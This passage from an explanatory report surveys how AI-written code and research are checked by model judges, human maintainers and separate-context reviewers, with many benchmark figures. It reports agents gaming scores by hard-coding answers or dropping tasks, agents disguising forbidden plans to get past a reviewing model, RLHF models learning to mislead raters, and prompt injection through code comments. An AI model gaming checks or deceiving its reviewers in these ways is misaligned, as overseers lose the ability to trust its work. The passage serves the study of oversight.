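There are only 12 cases, and most of them are debatable. The breakdown by agent adds up to only 11, seven on the nine ambiguous problems and four on the 145 clear ones. GPT-5's perfect record on clear problems therefore rests on about four cases, and a judge that misses a quarter of all gaming would still catch all four about a third of the time. GPT-5 missed two of the 12 cases overall, which is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 5% to 45%.

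The false-alarm rate is more certain. GPT-5 flagged one of roughly 286 innocent submissions on the clear problems, so its true rate on similar work is probably below 2%. The figures leave out any gaming that every method missed, because people only spot-checked the submissions that no method had flagged.

EvilGenie supports the claim that a capable model can read a short program and recognize hard-coded answers without wrongly flagging many honest solutions. Its results can't be used to rank the better judges, and they provide little evidence about larger tasks. Gabor and colleagues compare their figures with those of METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models. On METR's more complex tasks, a model judge had the same 17% miss rate as in EvilGenie, but its false-alarm rate was 4.6% rather than 1%.

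### Judging a long trajectory

When the work is a day of machine-learning research, the final code may look fine even if the agent gamed its task, so the judge has to read the trajectory. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, built HackBench, a benchmark of 169 such trajectories. In 41 of them the agent had gamed its task unprompted, and in the other 128 a model had inserted the gaming afterwards. The judge has to identify the single offending command in each trajectory, and the median trajectory contains 264 commands and over a million characters.

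The best judge on HackBench, Claude Opus 5, averaged 70% precision and 73% recall. GPT-5.6 Sol found nearly as many of the offending commands, but only 55% of the commands it flagged were correct. Identifying the exact command is harder than deciding whether a run contains gaming, so these scores are not comparable with EvilGenie's. Every run in HackBench contains gaming, so the benchmark can't measure how often a judge would flag a run that contains none.

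Reading more of the trajectory does not always help, because it may not contain the evidence the reviewer needs. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model 40 trajectories with the task and the result, but no records from the grader. The model's yes-or-no answers were right only 36% of the time, worse than chance. A trajectory shows what the agent tried, but a reviewer needs the grader's code and records to tell whether the attempt affected the score. The judges in *BAITBENCH* (2026), another test of gaming in machine-learning tasks, get some of this evidence in the form of the agent's calls to the evaluator and recomputed scores. They also get the agent's final code and the files it read and wrote.

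An agent's own report is even weaker evidence. In *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026), agents had to match orders with delivery records, and their visible score was the share of orders on their list that they had marked complete. An agent could remove three of six orders from the list, finish the rest, and truthfully report that everything on the list was done. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could usually distinguish this sort of manipulation from honest failure using the log of the agent's actions. When it also had notes on what each action had changed, it caught 9 of 14 manipulation attempts and wrongly flagged one of 35 honest failures.

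The same model missed a trick that its prompt had not named. Some scripted agents raised the share of orders marked complete by adding easy orders that nobody had asked for and completing those. The model flagged none of the first 5 runs and none of 25 new ones, even with a prompt that defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress. It usually described the extra orders correctly but classed the run as an incomplete task, which shows that noticing what an agent did is a separate step from recognizing that it defeats the purpose. Flash-Lite is a small model, and a stronger one might have made the connection.

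*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which judges often dismissed gaming as poor engineering. They also tended to clear a run when the user in the transcript had accepted the work without noticing the trick.

### OpenAI's Codex reviewer

Most deployed reviewers look for ordinary mistakes more than for cheating. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the one that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex models. Earlier reviewers mostly got the diff, perhaps with a little surrounding code. GPT-5 found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI's team also let it search the whole repository and run code. Dedicated training improved the reviewer further.

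A model reviewer needs access to the rest of the repository because, with only the diff, it can report problems that the code already handles. Cloudflare began by giving a model the diff alone, and the model advised engineers to add error handling to functions that already had it. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) describes a similar case, in which one reviewer warned that an app would crash when a product was missing. A second reviewer opened a file outside the change and found that the app already handled missing products, which gave Copilot grounds to drop the warning.

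By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer handled more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day, as well as every pull request inside the company. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests.

These percentages are only a rough guide to precision. An author may ignore a correct comment because the problem is trivial, or accept a mistaken one because an agent can make the change in a minute. The seven-point difference could mean that the reviewer is wrong more often about Codex's code, or just that people care less about polishing code they did not write. The figures also don't measure how many bugs remained in the 64% of Codex's pull requests that drew no comment. OpenAI accepts that the reviewer will miss some bugs because it weighs the value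 of each comment against the effort of checking it and the harm done by false alarms. It keeps a more sensitive judge for training.

In a separate experiment on missed problems, Trębacz and colleagues took problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, and measured how many the current reviewer found as they reduced the amount of reasoning it could do. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious problems. But its recall was consistently lower on Codex's code than on human code, and fell faster as its reasoning was reduced.

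Trębacz and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to check. One plausible reason is that a coding agent has already fixed the mistakes it can easily see, leaving the subtle ones. Another is that the same model writes and reviews the code, so it may overlook the same things both times. Either way, a company that saves money on reviews would lose the most on the code that people are least likely to have read. The experiment probably also overstates the reviewer's ability, since an earlier reviewer had already found every problem in it.

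Newer models still miss many critical bugs. GitHub's ReviewBench contains 219 pull requests from public projects. Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026) explains that its list of known problems comes from human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models, so it does not depend on one reviewer's past findings. Help Net Security reports that in GitHub's tests of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the best single-model setup caught 61.3% of the critical bugs on a budget of $3 per review.

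### Intent that nobody wrote down

A reviewer misses some things because the information it needs isn't in anything it can read. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that the reviewer often has no access to the developers' intentions and has to make calculated guesses. A July 2026 update to the Codex reviewer gives some idea of how much this affects reviews. Teams can now keep a file of review rules in the repository, and the reviewer applies those that cover the changed code.

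Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, gives the example of an internal notification that Codex sends to other programs. Renaming it would stop another OpenAI product, which listens for the old name, from receiving the message. The change looks harmless because the notification is marked as experimental and the renamed version compiles. The team therefore wrote a rule that reviewers should protect these notifications even while they are experimental.

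In OpenAI's main set of tests, the reviewer found 98% of the intended rule violations when it had the rules and 58.3% in the baseline. So the code and general knowledge of programming were enough for it to work out more than half of what the teams wanted, and it found most of the rest once someone had written the rule down in a sentence or two. The tests show that the reviewer can apply a rule it has been given, but not whether a team will think of the right rule before something breaks. Srikanth also found that broad rules produce many needless comments.

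A more capable reviewer can recover more of the intent that has left some trace, but it can't recover intent that has left none. It might find the program that depends on the old name, or an old discussion of why the name must stay. But suppose the company with the SQL database has an accountant whose monthly spreadsheet works only if rows with the same date come back in the order in which clerks entered them. SQL doesn't guarantee that order, the specification doesn't mention it, and the spreadsheet is on the accountant's laptop. A new database program that returns those rows in a different order would break the spreadsheet while meeting every written requirement. A careful reviewer might ask whether the order matters, but only someone who knows about the spreadsheet can answer.

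## What human reviewers add and where they fall short

The accountant in the last example knows something about the database that no reviewer could have read anywhere. People who have worked on a project for years have a lot of knowledge like this, including some of the project's history. OpenAI points out that code changes in public projects often come out of long discussions between contributors and the maintainers, who decide what goes into the project. A benchmark that copies only the problem description leaves out most of this discussion, but a maintainer who took part may remember which solutions the group rejected and why.

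Projects also have conventions that newcomers pick up slowly. METR's *Research Update* (2025) gives an example from stdlib, a large JavaScript library. The task was to write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. The agent's function began by checking the type of each input, although the instructions didn't mention such checks and the human version had none. Someone who knows stdlib would know whether functions in that part of the library check their inputs or leave that to the code that calls them.

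Human reviewers can also decide that a change shouldn't be made at all. A maintainer may turn down a feature that works because somebody would have to look after it for years. A test suite can't reject work on those grounds, since people write tests for changes they have already decided to make.

### Work that had passed its tests

METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 issues from two open-source projects, stdlib and hypothesis. Human maintainers had taken 1.3 hours on average to resolve them. METR scored the agent's code with the tests from the original human changes, which the agent never saw. The code passed 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points.

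METR then read 15 of the agent's submissions and judged that a maintainer could not merge any of them without substantial extra work. Eleven had also failed the tests, so only the other four are evidence about work that passes. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, two had other problems with code quality, and one got the core of the task wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original maintainers had taken to do the whole job.

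With four rejections out of four, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as about half. METR also made these judgments without asking the projects' maintainers and did not judge any human work for comparison.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) fixes both problems. Four active maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes, which covered 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The changes came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers which changes came from AI, but it did tell them that the changes had passed the tests, because the projects' usual automated checks could not run on such old versions of the code. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which nobody had told the agents to write.

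The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged years earlier, and they accepted only 68% of them. On average they rated these changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so finishing touches probably accounted for much of the disagreement. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68% to allow for these rejections, so a model whose changes were accepted 34% of the time scores 50%.

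Even after this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers were on average 24 points lower than their scores from the tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. The baseline is uncertain, since a sample of 47 is compatible with a true rate from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins don't account for this uncertainty.

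The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the change did not properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases where its passing code did not fix the issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind Anthropic's models.

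METR also expressed the results as a time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a human would take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both figures are rough because the benchmark's tasks do not vary much in length.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. In a small check of 27 issues, maintainers found valid work that had failed the tests on only one. But OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in at least 16% of the benchmark's problems, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller than METR's estimate.

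The half of the agents' passing work that maintainers rejected may still have had value. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a first review, and METR expects that better prompting would remove many of the faults. Teams can prevent some of these faults without a human reviewer by using a formatting tool and writing down their conventions. Maintainers are harder to replace when a change passes every test but doesn't fix the issue. Current models may also do better than those in the study, the newest of which came out in September 2025. METR found only weak evidence about whether the gap was growing.

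Neither study shows how well maintainers judge whether a change should be made, because every task came from a change the project had already decided to make.

### Solving a problem and choosing one

Two August 2026 studies from Anthropic's fellowship program offer better evidence on that kind of judgment. They tested how well models do parts of an AI safety researcher's job, and their results look contradictory at first.

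In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, checked its scores on three to five benchmarks, and tried again.

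The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that went from 60% to 90% would have closed three quarters of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A separate check disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

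Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven of these faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. This comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even so, starting an agent from a researcher's idea did not improve its results.

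People chose the faults and the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping this division of labor, in which a person decides how to measure a fault, agents search for methods, and people refine the promising ones. They note that agents have nothing to work towards when a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models can judge which research is worth doing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions, including how to anticipate attacks that nobody had designed tests for. Ten safety researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first scored alone, then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

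The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored one at least two points higher than the other. A model has to pick the proposal that researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and the rest were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would do so 77% of the time, based on the scores of people who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher.

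Each model's score could be off by about ten points either way, but general ability did not seem to help much. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general agent benchmarks.

The models made some of their errors on pairs of proposals that answered the same question, because they gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered it. Both the models and the researchers had been instructed not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 points.

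### How far experts agree

The 77% applies only to pairs that one expert found clear-cut. Across all the scores, the researchers barely agreed with each other. Baig and colleagues compared preferences between proposals for the same question with those of the two researchers from the other discussion pair:

| Judgments compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
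| Strongly confident, before discussion | 59% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion, at least two points apart | 83% |

Two people choosing at random between two options would agree 50% of the time. Discussion did not improve agreement overall, and helped only where the researchers ended up strongly confident. An organization that relies on one expert's opinion of a proposal should therefore ask how confident the expert is, and get a second opinion unless the expert is very confident.

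Based on recordings of the discussions, 23% of the researchers' disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. In 17%, one of the researchers had misread the proposal, which has nothing to do with expertise.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The objection seems fair, and both might do better with more time and resources. The benchmark is also limited because it measures agreement with experts, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which would have worked. A model with better judgment than the experts would lose points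 whenever it disagreed with them.

Two other studies suggest that solving a problem and choosing one are different skills. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models fixed research problems in AI development and measured how efficiently they designed experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with less than half as much computing. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist and found that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

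Once someone has turned an intent into a good measurement, agents may outperform experts at satisfying it. People still have an advantage in deciding what to measure and which work to do, which fits their use as reviewers of intent. But even experts are unreliable at these decisions when they work quickly and alone.

### Volume, fatigue and clean reports

Human reviewers can also run out of time. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues produced 1,601 training methods, far more than people could check by rerunning them. Each agent therefore had to write a short paper about its method before seeing any results, and a model checked that the paper matched the code.

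Having people read everything may not solve the problem either. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases in which agents did alignment research at Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred pull requests full of jargon, and researchers who looked through the logs often formed wrong impressions.

Careful reading is slow and tiring. Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), which draws on a study of reviews at Cisco, advises reviewers to read no more than about 400 lines at a time and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. At that rate, a reviewer would need about 20 sittings to read the 7,900-line compiler that an agent wrote for SpecBench, and an agent can write another one before the reviewer has finished.

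Reviewers who are short of time may be tempted to trust the automated report, an example of what psychologists call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues gave people a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it, because they missed events that the aid failed to point out. A list of passed tests could easily lead a code reviewer to stop looking for the kinds of fault the tests are supposed to catch.

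Reviewers don't always approve a change because it passed the tests. METR told its maintainers that the changes had passed, and they still rejected a large share of them, in some cases because the code did not fix the issue. But METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if other maintainers rated their reviews highly, and the human-written changes in the sample averaged only 17 lines. Maintainers who have many longer changes to review, little time and no bonus may be less careful.

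Giving reviewers less to read is a partial remedy, but if a model chooses what they see, they can't catch problems in what it leaves out. Withholding test results until a reviewer has formed an opinion can also help, but it takes more of the reviewer's time.

### Persuasion

An author can also make bad work look good to the person checking it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model using scores that predict which answers people will prefer. They asked people to judge answers from models before and after this training, with three to ten minutes for each answer.

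Training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. People accepted the trained models' wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming problems. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests people wrote.

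The size of this effect is now disputed. Researchers who later reviewed the study's code blamed much of the result on bugs in the training setup, and they did not find the effect after correcting one of the experiments. The study still clearly describes how approval could diverge from correctness, but its percentages are a poor guide to how often today's models mislead people.

More recent evidence shows agents trying to get past a reviewer. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, and in eight of these the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the reviewing model would approve it. One agent planned to defend training data modeled on a benchmark as "a generic pressure pattern". None of the eight methods ranked in the top three for its fault. The reviewing model read the agent's code as well as its description, so a misleading description alone was not enough to get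 a plan approved. A person who reads only an agent's summary lacks that protection. Chen and colleagues also warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Agents may mislead people without trying to. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do alignment research and build the evidence that each new generation of agents is safe. It argues that this could convince researchers that a dangerously misaligned system is safe, even if no agent sabotages the work, because people will miss some of the agents' honest mistakes on questions where human judgment is flawed. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but the wrong impressions at Arcadia Impact show how such a failure could begin.

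### Has human review become a formality?

Some developers think that human code review is already mostly a formality. Agents produce more code than anyone can read, as SpecBench argues, so a person who approves it is often just confirming that the tests passed. The maintainers' inconsistency supports this view, since they rejected about a third of the human changes that their projects had once accepted. METR also raises the possibility that the documentation and formatting standards they check for will become less important when agents do most of the work on a project, although it thinks this is somewhat unlikely.

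The opposite view is that review matters more now because agents are good at passing tests. A passing test suite is decent evidence that a person who wrote the code understood the task, but weaker evidence that an agent did. METR's maintainers found many faults that the tests had missed.

Both views are plausible because they are about different kinds of review. An approval that takes 30 seconds and relies on the test results adds almost nothing to the gate, so a company should not count it as a separate check. A reviewer who knows the project and has time to read the change can catch faults that the tests missed, but few companies could afford that kind of review for everything their agents write.

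Scarce human attention is probably best used before the work starts and on the few changes where a mistake would matter most. A person can read a two-page specification much more carefully than the 20,000 lines of code that an agent writes from it. It is also easiest to change course at this stage if the reviewer notices that nobody needs the feature, or that an accountant's spreadsheet depends on the order of the rows.

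## Giving the reviewer a separate context

If people read mainly the specifications and the riskiest changes, models have to review everything else. The easiest model to ask is the one that wrote the code, because it already has the code in its input. When the coding agent reports that the database program is finished, the company can type "check your work" into the same session. However, an agent asked this way tends to approve its own work.

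### Why a model approves its own work

A language model generates its answer from all the text in its input. By the end of a long session, that text includes the design the agent chose, its reasons for each shortcut, and often its own statement that the program works. A favourable review follows more naturally from that text than a critical one.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for SWE-bench issues and rate how correct each patch was. They compared ratings from the session that produced a patch with ratings from a new session, where the patch appeared in the user's message. In a new session, a patch that passed the tests got a higher rating than one that failed in 99% of random pairs. The figure fell to 92% when the model rated its patch in a follow-up message, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. Models gave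 higher ratings in the session that produced the patch, and most of the increase went to incorrect patches. The researchers also tested insecure patches that models had written by following malicious instructions hidden in code comments. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own earlier work.

The bias seems to come from the patch's place in the conversation. Telling a model in a new session that it had written the patch typically moved the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. When Khullar and colleagues put another model's patch where the reviewer's own reply would be, they got the 99% figure again. A developer who tests a self-review prompt on stored patches from other models would therefore miss the problem. Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. The test sessions were short, so they don't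 show how large the effect is after hours of work.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a similar effect by putting the same wrong answer either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The size of the blind spot is

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in own reply / share corrected in user's message)

The gap averaged 64.5% across 14 open models. At that rate, a model that corrects 80 of 100 errors in a user's message would correct only about 28 of them in its own reply. But the models were continuing to write, and nobody had asked them to check anything. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap.

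Tsui also took mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and presented them to the same models as someone else's work. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. So a new session can help a model catch errors it can recognize, but it may not recognize most of its real mistakes.

### Favouring text like its own

A new session removes the earlier conversation, but the work still reads like something the reviewer would have written. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that models that were better at recognizing their own news summaries also showed more *self-preference*, the tendency to favour their own output.

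Early measurements of self-preference bias were flawed because, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out, a strong model may be right to prefer its own answers. Later studies therefore counted only cases where the judge preferred its own answer even though it was worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that even this method overstates the bias. A question is probably hard for a model that got it wrong, so the model may vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it.

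To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model and asked the judge to vote again. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, had favoured its own worse answers 37.6% of the time on a set of general instructions, only 4.9 points more often than it favoured other models' worse answers. Correcting for this removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. In a rerun of the 2024 news-summary experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured their own worse summaries less than they favoured other models' worse summaries. Some bias remained elsewhere, particularly in larger models. All the judges were fairly old by current standards.

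Recent models show a clear preference for their own answers on a different measure. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, which were shown in random order without the models' names. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was almost three positions. Revealing the names reduced the bias slightly.

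Every judge ranked the same answers, so the quality of the answers cannot explain the difference. Shared taste could explain it, since a model that favors long lists of sources will write them and also rank answers that contain them higher. Ansari and colleagues had no completed physician rankings for comparison, so they can't tell which judges were mistaken.

This bias probably matters more for choosing between several candidates than for approving a single change. When the same models rated answers on a five-point scale, four rated their own clearly higher than the other judges did, two about the same and two lower. These ratings also depend on how strict each judge generally is. Still, the judges in this study saw only the answers, so a fresh session alone can't remove whatever self-preference a model has, though using a reviewer from another model family might.

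### Anthropic's generator and evaluator

Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) describes a system that uses separate agents to produce and review work. Its designer, Prithvi Rajasekaran, had noticed that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see that it was mediocre, especially in visual design, where no test can determine whether the work is good.

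His harness, the program that runs the agents and passes work between them, has three roles. The planner turns a prompt of one to four sentences into a full product specification. The generator builds the application one feature at a time. The evaluator then opens the running application in a browser and clicks through it as a user would. It also checks the database and the interfaces that other programs call. It grades each feature on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade is below its threshold, the feature fails and the generator gets a detailed report.

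The reports were specific. In one test, the agents built a program for making retro video games, and its rectangle tool was supposed to fill an area with tiles. The evaluator found that the tool placed tiles only where the user started and stopped dragging, and that the fill function existed in the code but did not run properly when the user released the mouse. A reviewer with only the code might have seen the function and assumed that it worked.

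Separating the roles did not make the evaluator strict. In early runs it found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed bugs in less obvious places. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its prompt, which took several rounds before the grading seemed reasonable to him. He found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work. This is perhaps the best practical argument for separation, since a developer can tune the evaluator without making the generator hesitant.

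He gave the game-maker prompt to the full harness and to a single agent, both running Claude Opus 4.5.

| | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20 minutes | $9 | Characters appeared but did not respond to the controls |
| Full harness | 6 hours | $200 | A playable game with rough physics and some remaining bugs |

The harness clearly produced the better program, but this is one comparison, and the harness also had a planner and over 20 times the budget. Rajasekaran tuned the evaluator to match his own judgment and also judged the results. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

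In a later run with Claude Opus 4.6, the harness built a music production program for $124.70, of which three rounds of evaluation cost $10.39, or about 8%. The evaluator found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. Opus 4.6 could now do easier tasks without the evaluator. Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth paying for when the model cannot do a task reliably alone.

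The generator knew the evaluator's standards. In an earlier experiment with web page design, Rajasekaran put the same four grading criteria in both agents' prompts. In the application harness, before each piece of work, the two agents negotiated a "sprint contract" that set out what the generator would build and how the evaluator would check it. One contract had 27 criteria for a level editor. So the harness separates context but gives the generator a target, and the generator learns from the evaluator's reports how close it is. No weights change, but within a run the generator can still fit its work to what this evaluator rewards.

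The design experiment shows that criteria can strongly influence an author. Pages improved on the first attempt, before the evaluator gave any feedback, and they began to look alike when the criteria included a phrase about museum-quality design. Sharing criteria with the author is a sensible way to get better work, but it makes the evaluator's approval weaker evidence about anything the criteria leave out.

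Anthropic sells a similar arrangement as part of its Managed Agents service. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* explains that the customer writes a rubric for the agent to work towards, and a grader applies it in a separate context window so that the agent's implementation choices don't influence the verdict. The agent then gets the grader's explanation for its next attempt.

### Cross-Context Review

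Rajasekaran's harness changed several things at once. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested the fresh session in a more controlled way. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each piece then received five planted errors, 150 in all. For example, a function that counted business days treated Saturday as a working day, and a script credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic had created.

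The same model reviewed every piece under four conditions, three times each. A program compared its findings with the list of planted errors. Precision is the share of findings that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review found. F1 combines them into one figure that is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a reviewer reports four problems in a tutorial with five planted errors, and two of the four are right. Precision is 50%, recall is 40% and F1 is 44%. Song calculated F1 for each review and then averaged the results.

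| Review | What the reviewer had | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session, one pass | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second pass | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| New session with the request | The request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Cross-Context Review | The work | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

Cross-Context Review did significantly better than a second pass in the same session, which supports running a second review in a new session. However, it was not significantly better than a single pass in the same session. Song notes that a new session is often cheaper, because the model reads about 5,000 tokens instead of a conversation of 50,000 or more.

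The first version of the paper made a stronger claim, that Cross-Context Review beat all three alternatives and that the ranking held in every run. Song later found that Cross-Context Review had come first only in the first run, with an F1 of 37.2%, and had scored 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two. He also excluded one run of the single-pass condition because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so he couldn't confirm that a model had produced them. With that run included, Cross-Context Review's advantage over each of the three alternatives would have been statistically significant.

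The reviews in new sessions were also in English, while those in the original sessions were in Korean. The matching program looked for keywords from a Korean answer list, so it may have given the English reviews too little credit. The model may also reason better in English. Finally, the program counted findings about real errors as false alarms if the errors had not been planted.

Even the best condition found only about 1.4 of the five planted errors in each piece and made about three other comments that matched none of them. A fresh session with this model and prompt would be a poor sole reviewer, even though it did better than the alternatives.

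The small difference between the single-pass conditions seems to conflict with the clear effect that Khullar and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Claude planted the errors in separate sessions, so the conversation that produced a tutorial probably contained no reasoning in defence of them that could bias the same-session reviewer. The gap could be larger for an agent's own mistakes, but Tsui's result suggests that the model would fail to recognize many of those in any session.

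### What to show the reviewer

A developer who starts a new session must decide what to put in it. *Sequential subagents*, a UT Austin lecture on coding with agents, warns that a new context does not make the model smarter. The new context helps only if the reviewer gets suitable evidence and a clear job.

| Material | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The work alone | A short input with no story attached | The reviewer has to guess what the work is for |
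| The request | Evidence of the intent | The reviewer may check only what the request lists |
| The author's explanation | Reasons for choices that look odd | The reasons may persuade the reviewer to excuse a fault |
| The trajectory | Evidence of how the author got the result | A long record that may include the author's arguments |

Song's reviewers scored 28.6% without the request and 23.8% with it, but the difference was not quite significant. In a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song hid the request from reviewers that used a different model from the author's. F1 rose from 24.0% to 27.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 26.8% to 29.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-5.4's hardly changed, going from 32.3% to 32.1%. Song did not test these differences for significance, and Flash's gain shrinks to less than a point if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing. He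 suggests that a reviewer with a list of requirements may tick them off and overlook other faults.

These experiments could not measure the main drawback of hiding the request, because none of the 30 pieces was a competent solution to the wrong problem. Most of the planted errors were wrong facts, contradictions and similar faults that a careful reader could find in the work itself. Without the specification, a reviewer of the database program couldn't know that queries must be able to combine features, and might mistake a program with isolated features for a deliberately simple tool. IEEE's rule that independent reviewers form their own understanding of the problem also depends on someone telling them what the problem is. A reviewer of intent therefore needs the request, even if a second reviewer without it finds more errors.

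The author's explanation is a better thing to remove from the reviewer's context. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) found that carefully worded descriptions of a code change could make model reviewers miss known security holes, and that removing the descriptions let the reviewers catch the holes they had missed. Those descriptions were deliberate attacks, but an honest agent's summary could have a similar, milder effect, because it presents each shortcut with the reason the agent found convincing.

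Removing the whole description would also remove useful information. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (2026) found that developers consider a statement of purpose and an explanation of the code important in most pull requests. The reviewer can get the purpose from the original task or bug report, written by whoever wanted the change, without seeing the author's defence of its code. If the author wrote the only statement of purpose, an agent that misunderstood the task would easily pass this check, because the reviewer would be comparing its code with the same misunderstanding.

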